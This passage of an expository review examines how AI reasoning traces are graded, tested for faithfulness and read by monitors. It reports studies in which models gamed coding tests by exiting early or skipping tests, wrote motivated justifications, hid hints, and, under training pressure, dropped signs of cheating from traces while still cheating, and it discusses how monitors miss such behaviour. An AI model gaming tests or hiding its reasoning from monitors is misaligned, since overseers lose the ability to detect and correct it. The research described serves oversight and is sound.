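Ling and colleagues conclude that not knowing the answer doesn't cause flawed reasoning. But their results don't show that giving a grader the answer does no harm. The answer might help a grader find errors in solutions with wrong answers and make it more likely to miss errors in solutions with right ones. These effects would cancel out in an average, and the study doesn't report the two kinds of solution separately.

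### Hiding the answer from the grader

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceLift, a training method in which the grader never receives the answer. A planner model writes only the reasoning, and an executor model uses it to produce the answer or computer program. A reward model grades the reasoning from the problem and the reasoning alone, without the executor's output or any test results.

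To train this reward model, Han and colleagues used 6,000 mathematics and programming problems. They removed the final answers and finished code from the reference reasoning, then had a model write flawed versions of it. An AI judge scored every version for qualities such as coherence and choice of strategy.

The correct answer still influenced the scores, because the AI judge could see it when scoring the training examples, and one of the criteria was how well the reasoning supported that answer. More seriously, the instructions for the flawed mathematics traces required each one to imply a wrong answer, so bad reasoning was deliberately paired with wrong answers in the mathematics half of the data. A reward model could do well by working out which answer a trace was leading to, without learning to recognise a flawed argument for a right answer. Deleting the last line doesn't prevent this,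 because the calculation just before it usually reveals the answer.

The method then brings the outcome back in openly. The planner's reward is

0.5 × *success* + 0.5 × *quality* × *uplift*

where *success* comes from checking the executor's output, *quality* is the hidden-answer grade from 0 to 1, and *uplift* is how much the trace raises the executor's success rate compared with having no trace. On programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy to 54.9%, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on success. Without the uplift term, accuracy was 51.6%, slightly worse than ignoring the reasoning altogether. The quality grade seems to have helped only when the outcome confirmed that the trace was useful. Han and colleagues didn't test a grader that could see the answer, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it made any difference.

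The formula also has the odd effect of penalizing good reasoning more than bad reasoning when both reduce the executor's success equally. A trace that makes the executor less successful has negative uplift, so a higher quality grade lowers the reward. With an uplift of −1/3, a trace graded 0.9 loses 0.15 points, while one graded 0.2 loses 0.03.

### The trade-off

If a grader knows that the answer to a mathematical solution is wrong, they know the solution contains an error and can keep looking for it. But knowing that the answer is right makes flawed steps look better than they are. Hiding the answer removes the useful clue and only partly removes the bias, since a capable grader may work out the answer and a human grader may already believe it.

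Whether a grader should know the answer depends on what the grade is for. Someone deciding whether to trust a solution should use all the evidence available, including whether the answer is right. In training, the reward usually already includes whether the answer is right, so a reasoning grade that also reflects this counts it twice and adds little information about the steps. Measuring the reasoning separately requires a grader who hasn't seen the answer.

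One compromise is to have the grader record a grade before seeing the answer, and afterwards change it only if they can point to a specific step as the reason. None of these studies tested this procedure, but it would let the grader use a wrong answer as a clue without lowering the grade for that alone. The grader would have to reread solutions with right answers too, or errors missed in them the first time would go unnoticed.

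## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A grader can assess a reasoning trace correctly and still be wrong about the model that wrote it. After correctly judging a derivation valid, the grader may expect the model to solve a new version of the problem, but the model may fail if it had only memorised the answer. Similarly, a trace that gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan will mislead a bank if the model refused because of the applicant's name.

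Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning explains its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of the past year's papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000) treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

### How to test the connection

Most tests change the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used several versions that later studies have adapted. The simplest cuts the trace off early and makes the model answer at once. For example, if the trace works out 15% of 80 by finding 10%, which is 8, and adding half of that, a researcher can cut it off after "10% of 80 is 8". If the model already answers 12, it didn't need the rest of the trace.

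Another test inserts a mistake into the reasoning, such as "half of 8 is 3", and has the model continue from there. If the answer changes from 12 to 11, the model is using that step. If the answer stays at 12, the model either didn't use the step or corrected the mistake. A more drastic version replaces the whole trace with dots.

In the 2023 experiments, answers depended on traces much more in some tasks than in others, and this dependence wasn't closely related to how much the traces improved accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that answers depended on traces most in two sets of algebra and logic problems, perhaps because the models struggled to do them without a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its traces more than both smaller and larger models from the same family.

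Another kind of test examines the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from these activations. They can also use a "logit lens", which feeds a middle layer's activations into the model's output stage to see which word is most likely at that point. If either method reveals the answer long before it appears in the trace, the model seems to have reached it early.

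Each test can mislead in its own way. If changing the trace changes the answer, the text affected the answer, but perhaps only because garbled text confused the model. If the answer stays the same, the trace may still be accurate, since the model could do the same calculation internally and then write it out. Deleting a step can also have no effect just because another step repeats its content. And a probe may find information that the model never uses.

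Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) combined the two approaches in a small pilot, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. They overwrote a model's activations at the position of the trace with activations from a run without a trace. This had a clear effect on the answer to two of three logic problems, but on both factual questions it had no more effect than overwriting activations elsewhere. The pilot used eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters, so it can't establish a general pattern, but larger studies have found a similar split between recall and multi-step problems.

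### Guessing which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps of a trace influenced later ones. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school-level word problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could make a difference. In symbols, an earlier sentence *c* influences a target sentence *t* if

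M(question, all sentences before *t*) ≉ M(question, all sentences before *t* except *c*)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Another language model judged the difference in meaning, and the researchers used only clear-cut cases.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, people also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

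Pooling people's judgments helped somewhat. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of these majority choices as 42% in their abstract and 40% in their results. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the number was still in the original question.

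The example also shows that the test measures only whether a deletion changes the next sentence, not whether it changes the answer. A model that puts off mentioning the 60 metres will probably still use the number. The study is therefore good evidence that people can't predict the effect of editing a trace, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

Scores also differed widely between the models. People averaged 29% overall, but 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3's. Some of this gap could come from the choice of questions, since there were only about 25 for each model.

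### Deliberating after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer and whether its trace reveals this. They call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

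The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in a trace in three ways. They used a probe, forced the model to answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had committed to. On easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini's predictions caught up only later. On harder questions, all three methods began near chance and mostly improved together.

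Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the trace. A difference in rates near zero means that the answer becomes clear in the text about as fast as it forms inside the model.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is stark for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, which still showed a sizeable mismatch on hard questions.

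When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident in its final choice before writing a word, according to the probe. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while its confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one for an older version of the language. At step 38, the trace began to discuss the difference between versions, and the text and the probe's top answer both changed to another answer.

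The text a model writes after the probe becomes confident of its answer may still be useful, because the model might be checking its work. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on the easier questions. This cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so the omitted text did help occasionally. On the harder questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut the text by half and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

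They also looked at moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden insight. They write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Their counts for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions show a smaller difference. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher, and 4.5% in the others. They also didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift. Such a moment is therefore weak evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but it doesn't show when the shift happened.

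### Nine models, step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when models commit to the correct answer with when they write it, across nine open models and seven sets of problems. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace. Their alignment score is the share of steps on which these two yes-or-no measures agree. If a model commits at step 3 of a ten-step trace and writes the answer at step 8, the measures disagree on steps 3 to 7, so alignment is 50%.

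The average score was 61.9%. Scores varied much more between sets of problems than between models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 91.4% on a set of logic problems but 28.0% on a set of planning problems. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on the same planning problems.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of detections, the internal signal disagreed with the text but barely changed during the step. They interpret these steps as the model continuing to write plausible reasoning after it had settled on an answer. To test this, they replaced the text of these steps. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, well within chance, and it fell more when they replaced neighbouring or random steps instead. Cutting traces off at these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting them off at random, though part of that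 difference may be because these steps tend to come later.

These results support the view that much of this text is dispensable, but they are less clear about the order of events. The category, as Li and colleagues describe it, could include steps where the signal stayed low after the correct answer had appeared in the trace, for instance because the model was listing the options. They also report that 85% of these detections occurred without "premature convergence", their term for cases where the signal settles at least two steps before the answer appears. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all of them follow an early decision. The 58% is best read as the share of mismatches in which the signal had stopped moving.

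The alignment score also needs careful interpretation because it tracks only the correct answer. A model that neither considers nor writes the correct answer would score 100%, which is one reason Li and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers separately.

Reading the text alone didn't reveal these patterns. Three AI judges that saw only the written reasoning agreed well with one another, but they classified 82% of the cases they inspected differently from what the internal measurements indicated. So agreement between observers doesn't show that they have understood the process.

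The two studies seem to conflict on one point. Boppana and colleagues found the closest match between text and internal state on hard questions, where one would expect the trace to be most useful. Li and colleagues found lower alignment where traces improved accuracy more (r = −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set). But that correlation came largely from the planning problems, and it wasn't significant when the researchers compared ranks instead of raw values.

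### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

In their study of models rewarded only for right answers, Yu and colleagues proposed two measures that a developer can follow during training. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a graded version of the early-answer test. For a trace of T tokens (words or word fragments), let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when it has only the first k tokens, and p(T) the probability with the full trace. Then

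CIR = average over k = 1, …, T of JS(p(k), p(T))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, with H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

If the probability of the eventual answer jumps from near 0 to 90% halfway through the trace, the CIR is about 0.26, but it is only about 0.05 if the same jump comes a tenth of the way through. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the trace had no effect on the answer, or that its first few lines produced the answer and the rest checked it.

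Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can get an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two resulting answers are the same, and 0 otherwise

If the trace contains everything needed, seeing the question should add nothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lenient test, since a trace can pass with steps missing. The formula also doesn't require the answer to be right. A low score is more informative, because it means a reader can't reconstruct the solution from the trace.

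Training a 3-billion-parameter model to give right answers lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Only tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points reliably improved on both measures. Elsewhere, better answers often came with vaguer traces. On matrix puzzles, for example, the traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate matrices.

To see whether the model needed its traces, the researchers retrained it to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about 5 percentage points better on average without traces. On tasks where either score was high, it did 18 points better when trained with traces. This supports the reading that a low CIR usually meant the model wasn't using its trace, not just a quick start.

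Developers can raise these measures through training. On eight tasks where both had fallen close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, then rewarded it for right answers as before. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without the stronger model's traces and with little or no loss of accuracy. A model could raise its SR just by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies. Higher scores on these measures don't guarantee that the reasoning is valid.

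### When a trace leaves something out

In another common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its trace never mentions the professor, they count the trace as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated this test with three small models and found that at least 80% of traces failed.

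They object that leaving out one influence isn't the same as misdescribing the process. A model's computation runs through many parallel paths, so any readable account must omit most of it. The same traces also did better on other tests. For one model, at least half of the failed traces that they could examine contained a step that changed the model's answer when the model was made to "unlearn" it. They also found that a trace can transmit part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this can happen. The hidden information nudges choices within the reasoning, but the result still sounds plausible, so an observer looking for logical holes may find none.

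Another argument from Zaman and Srivastava is less convincing. They sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would produce at least one mention about 90% of the time, and a user who read one trace would usually see no mention of it. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

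Hint tests may also become less useful as models change. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

### Are traces reasoning at all?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that some passages may make sense as reasoning. But they say that the sense may be accidental, and that people should decide whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself rather than by how sensible the trace looks.

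Their main evidence is that models can benefit from traces with the wrong content. In the maze experiments, training on traces from unrelated mazes worked about as well as training on the right ones. Accuracy dipped when the researchers mixed proper and shuffled traces, but it was high when all the traces were of one kind, which suggests that the model needed a consistent pattern more than a correct one. In question-answering tasks, models trained on incorrect traces with right answers outperformed models trained on correct traces. The length of a trace did not indicate effort either. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when given an open space with no walls, where the path was trivial.

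In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling words to jog one's memory. His hypothesis is that the text makes the model more likely to retrieve something useful, whatever the words mean. The same article describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a written trace. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view in the article and says that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He points to the published reasoning behind its solution to the unit distance problem in geometry, but that text was a rewritten summary, not the raw trace.

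The maze and question-answering experiments show that a trace doesn't need correct content to be useful, but not that a model ignores correct content when it has it. Most of them used models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned on narrow tasks, because those were the only tasks where they could check every step. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems as evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but in that study the full trace raised acceptance by only about two points.

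Part of their argument also conflicts with the evidence from probes. They say that reading an "aha" as a sudden realisation isn't justified, because models have no internal state that could change in that way. Yet in the Python example, the answer that researchers could read from the model's activations changed at about the same time as the text. The probe results fit well with the weaker claim that the word "aha" doesn't reliably mark such a change.

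The argument that written reasoning does produce the answer rests on tasks a model can't do without writing its reasoning out. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* includes the objection that hint tests find omissions only where the hidden reasoning is trivial. A model can use a hint like "the professor says B" without writing anything down, but it may have to write out a long chain of steps that depend on one another.

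METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be decoded, for example by solving a riddle and adding 4. METR first measured how often each model could decode each clue without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't decode that way, it found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of decoding it.

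That result depends on a deliberately relaxed standard. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. This passes because the trace contains the steps, even though the stated source is false. Under a strict standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace, models often failed even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently. Its findings therefore cover whether the necessary steps appear in the trace, not whether the model honestly explains why it took them.

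The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a trace can contain the calculation that produced an answer and still give the wrong reason for doing it. What an observer can infer from a trace depends on whether the model needed it. Someone with access to the model can check this by asking the same question many times without allowing a trace, as METR did with its clues. If the model still gives the same answer, the trace may be accurate but wasn't necessary. If it almost never does, the written steps probably contributed. The check has to be repeated for each new model, because a trace that a small model needs may be unnecessary for its successor. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answers to the easier questions earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

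## What monitoring studies show about predicting behaviour from reasoning

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the answer. A company running an AI agent (a model that takes actions such as editing files) may only want to know whether the agent is cheating or about to break a rule. It can have a monitor, usually another language model, read the agent's work and raise an alarm. Researchers can then check the alarms against what the agent did, which is often easier to establish than whether its reasoning was sound.

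### What a monitor reads and predicts

Some monitors receive only the agent's actions and final output. Others receive only the trace, or the trace along with everything else. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the last two kinds.

Monitoring tasks also differ. A monitor may have to judge why a model gave its answer, for example whether a hint in the prompt changed it. It may have to work out what steps the model took, such as whether it edited the tests its code was supposed to pass. Or it may have to predict what the model will do from the trace, without seeing the output. A trace can be good for one task and useless for another. If a model writes that it will edit the test file but gives no reason, a monitor can predict the edit but can't explain it.

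A monitor can predict behaviour without grading the reasoning, and badly reasoned text can be easy to monitor. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which an OpenAI model notes that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a function so that it always reports success. This is a poor way to fix a program, but the trace leaves little doubt about what the model will do next.

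A well-written reasoning trace can also mislead a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models for exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt. In their traces, the models mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, but their answers could be three times too long. A monitor that relied on such a trace would predict the wrong behaviour, even though a grader might find nothing wrong with it.

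### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2025, define monitorability as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) quotes this wording. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition in its *Technical primer* (2026), which also covers whether a system is working as intended.

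The metric proposed by Guan and colleagues is easiest to follow for hints. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, with and without a hint that the answer is B, and a monitor judges from each trace whether the hint influenced the answer. Nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular B, because the model might have chosen B anyway. The metric therefore starts by estimating the smallest share of B answers that the hint could have caused:

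R = (share answering B with the hint − share answering B without it) / share answering B with the hint

It then calculates

sensitivity = min(1, share of hinted B answers flagged / R)

score = sensitivity × √(*s*₁ × *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the share of other answers left unflagged when the hint is present, and *s*₀ is the share of all answers left unflagged when it is absent.

Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 attempts without the hint and 50 of 100 with it. Then R is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 0.6, so the hint caused at least 30 of the 50 B answers. If the monitor flags 24 of those 50, or 48%, its sensitivity is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.8. If it also leaves 45 of the 50 other hinted answers and 90 of the 100 unhinted ones unflagged, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are both 0.9, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

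This score uses 30, the minimum number of B answers the hint could have caused. The true number is higher if the hint also pushed some attempts away from B. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore also calculates sensitivity with an upper bound. In this example, the hint could have caused all 50 B answers, which would lower the sensitivity to 0.48.

The score a monitor would get by chance also varies. In the example, a monitor that flagged half of all responses at random would score 0.42. If the hint had caused only a fifth of the B answers, a monitor that flagged a random 20% of responses would score 0.8. High scores therefore mean little unless the hint has a strong effect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores only questions that pass an eligibility check. It uses 60% of each question's responses for the check and the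 rest for the score, so that the same lucky responses can't affect both.

### Catching cheats on coding tasks

The best-known evidence for monitoring comes from an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, published in March 2025. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model on programming tasks, the model found two ways to cheat that worked in almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating with or without access to the reasoning traces. They could check its judgments against a simple text search that identified both cheats afterwards.

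| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Alarms that matched a known cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Traces, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the traces raised the catch rate by 35 points, and the share of alarms that matched a known cheat fell only slightly. The last column probably understates both monitors' accuracy, because the monitors were meant to catch any kind of cheating and the text search covered only these two kinds.

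The 95% applies to two common cheats that the researchers already knew about. Baker and colleagues say they found few cheats that their monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically. They also found that rewarding a model for traces that satisfy the monitor can, after prolonged training, remove the signs of cheating from the traces without stopping the cheating. So a catch rate measured on ordinary traces may not hold for traces from a model trained this way.

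Reading traces helps monitors more with some models than with others. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a hidden side task alongside their main one. Access to traces raised monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's traces, which may have left out useful details. Monitors also caught Claude very often without its traces, so there was less room for improvement.

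METR found that more capable models were better both at monitoring and at completing side tasks unnoticed. When monitors couldn't see reasoning traces, an agent's chance of completing a side task unnoticed seemed to depend on how capable it was relative to the monitor. This makes GPT-4o's success at monitoring a stronger model by reading its traces more notable.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that works towards a conclusion chosen in advance, stressing the points in its favour and playing down those against it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced it in a small model, Llama 3 8B. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and in four others for preferring one kind of option, such as a larger payment later over a smaller one now. They then gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles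 that conflicted with its training, and told it to reason through them before answering.

As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and wrote more justifications for breaking it. One trace contained the argument that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Such a trace may be faithful, since the model may have reached its answer by that argument. A trace could therefore pass a test of faithfulness and still mislead a monitor.

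The researchers compared the untrained Llama 3 8B with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on two tasks. In the first, a judge rated reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). In the second, a monitor decided whether a response followed the constitution, once from the answer alone and once from both the answer and the trace.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the reasoning | Researchers disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts | Same rating as a researcher in 27 of 50 cases, and within one point in 46 |
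| Violations caught from the answer alone but missed with the trace | Increased during training in all five settings | 0 to 2 of about 60, with no increase |

When the researchers reduced the ratings to "genuine" or "motivated", Gemini's agreement with the human rater was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. That check used one researcher and 50 responses from one setting, so it is a modest test. Gemini also reasoned before rating each response, so its advantage may not come from size alone.

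The results for the small monitor show that traces can lead it to withdraw a correct alarm, but not that it would do better overall without them. The models broke the constitution more often as training went on, so the number of violations the monitor missed because of the trace could rise even if the traces became no more persuasive. That count also leaves out any violations the monitor caught only because it had the trace.

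Even so, the pattern resembles the results for weaker AI judges. This matters in practice because AI companies often use small monitors to save time and money, as Howe and Carroll point out. The larger monitor did well against an 8-billion-parameter model, but that doesn't show it could detect motivated reasoning in a model more capable than itself.

### What models disclose and what monitors catch

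A monitor can fail because the trace omits something or because the monitor misreads what the trace includes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured these two failures separately in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with eight kinds of misleading hint. An AI judge checked whether each model mentioned the hint, and a separate monitor looked for misbehaviour.

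Monitors didn't always flag a model that disclosed using a hint, or miss one that hid it. In one case, a model openly wrote that it had relied on a misleading hint, but the monitor classed this as a reasonable use of the information. In another, a model gave a plausible justification for the hinted answer instead of the real reason, and the monitor still flagged it. Models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong answer that researchers had inserted into the model's own response than a hint based on information the model wasn't supposed to use.

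The monitor missed fairly little but raised many false alarms. The researchers' measure of false alarms reached 54.7% for one model, Qwen3-14B. However, as they describe them, their two measures don't count errors directly:

missed cases = (1 − share of all responses flagged) × share switched to the hinted answer

false alarms = share of all responses flagged × share that kept the original answer

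If hints switch 20% of answers and leave 75% unchanged, a perfect monitor would flag exactly the 20% that switched. These formulas would instead give it 16% missed cases and 15% false alarms, because multiplying the overall rates is correct only if the monitor flags responses at random.

The finding that the monitor raised too many alarms probably holds despite this problem. To reach 54.7%, the monitor must have flagged at least that share of Qwen3-14B's responses, while hints changed only about 20% to 27% of answers across the models. So it must have flagged many responses where the hint hadn't changed the answer. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because a model can consider using forbidden information and then decide against it.

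Yang and colleagues also found that longer explanations reduced the rate of missed cases, and that methods for shortening traces made models less likely to disclose hints. The effect of shortening isn't settled, since *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports exceptions.

### Cheating that the trace leaves out

Hints may make monitoring look easier than it is. If a trace repeats a hint from the prompt, the monitor can succeed just by matching the two. Yan and Hewitt avoided this by giving two versions of a model identical prompts and changing only what each version had been rewarded for. They rewarded one for doing the task properly and the other for exceeding a word limit, favouring Google's Gemini when comparing answers, or writing programs that passed only some tests.

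The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task and the trace but not the output, and had to judge whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The wrongly rewarded models cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. Across nine combinations of model and task, the average score on Guan and colleagues' metric was 0.13, and the highest was 0.31.

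The score may understate how useful these monitors are. If all the cheating comes from the training, a monitor that catches 18% of it with no false alarms scores 0.18, while one that flips a coin scores about 0.25. The first monitor's alarms would be far more useful, but it would still miss 82% of the cheating, which is a serious failure.

The traces mostly discussed what the prompt asked for, and the prompt didn't mention the faulty reward. Yan and Hewitt therefore had a language model guess from examples what the training was rewarding. They then included this guess in the prompts during further training. This raised average scores by 42 or 24 percentage points, depending on the metric, and the traces began to mention the behaviour that the reward favoured.

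### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Monitors that read traces depend on models writing out their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this might be a temporary result of how developers train models. Rewarding good-looking answers could change the traces too, since the same parts of a model may produce both.

Chain-of-thought monitorability had measurably declined by late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning traces "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

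In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

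These times are how long the problems take people, not how long they take the model. The problem length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a broader set of tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

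METR found that models almost always write out the necessary steps, but this finding applies only to clues they couldn't decode without writing. Fewer tasks will meet that condition as models get better at solving problems without writing, though models may still write useful traces for problems they could solve without them.

In their November study, OpenAI's researchers looked at what drives the change using two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any training in reasoning also reasoned better without traces, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more capable models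 will be harder to monitor through their traces.

Trace length isn't a reliable substitute for these measures. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* studied models that can pass each word through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation without writing more. When the researchers doubled the number of passes from four to eight, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in trace length.

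Models' control over their reasoning traces has also improved. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little such control. According to 凤凰网, AISI had found by December that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when instructed to, though they still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. These tests measure whether models can do this when instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

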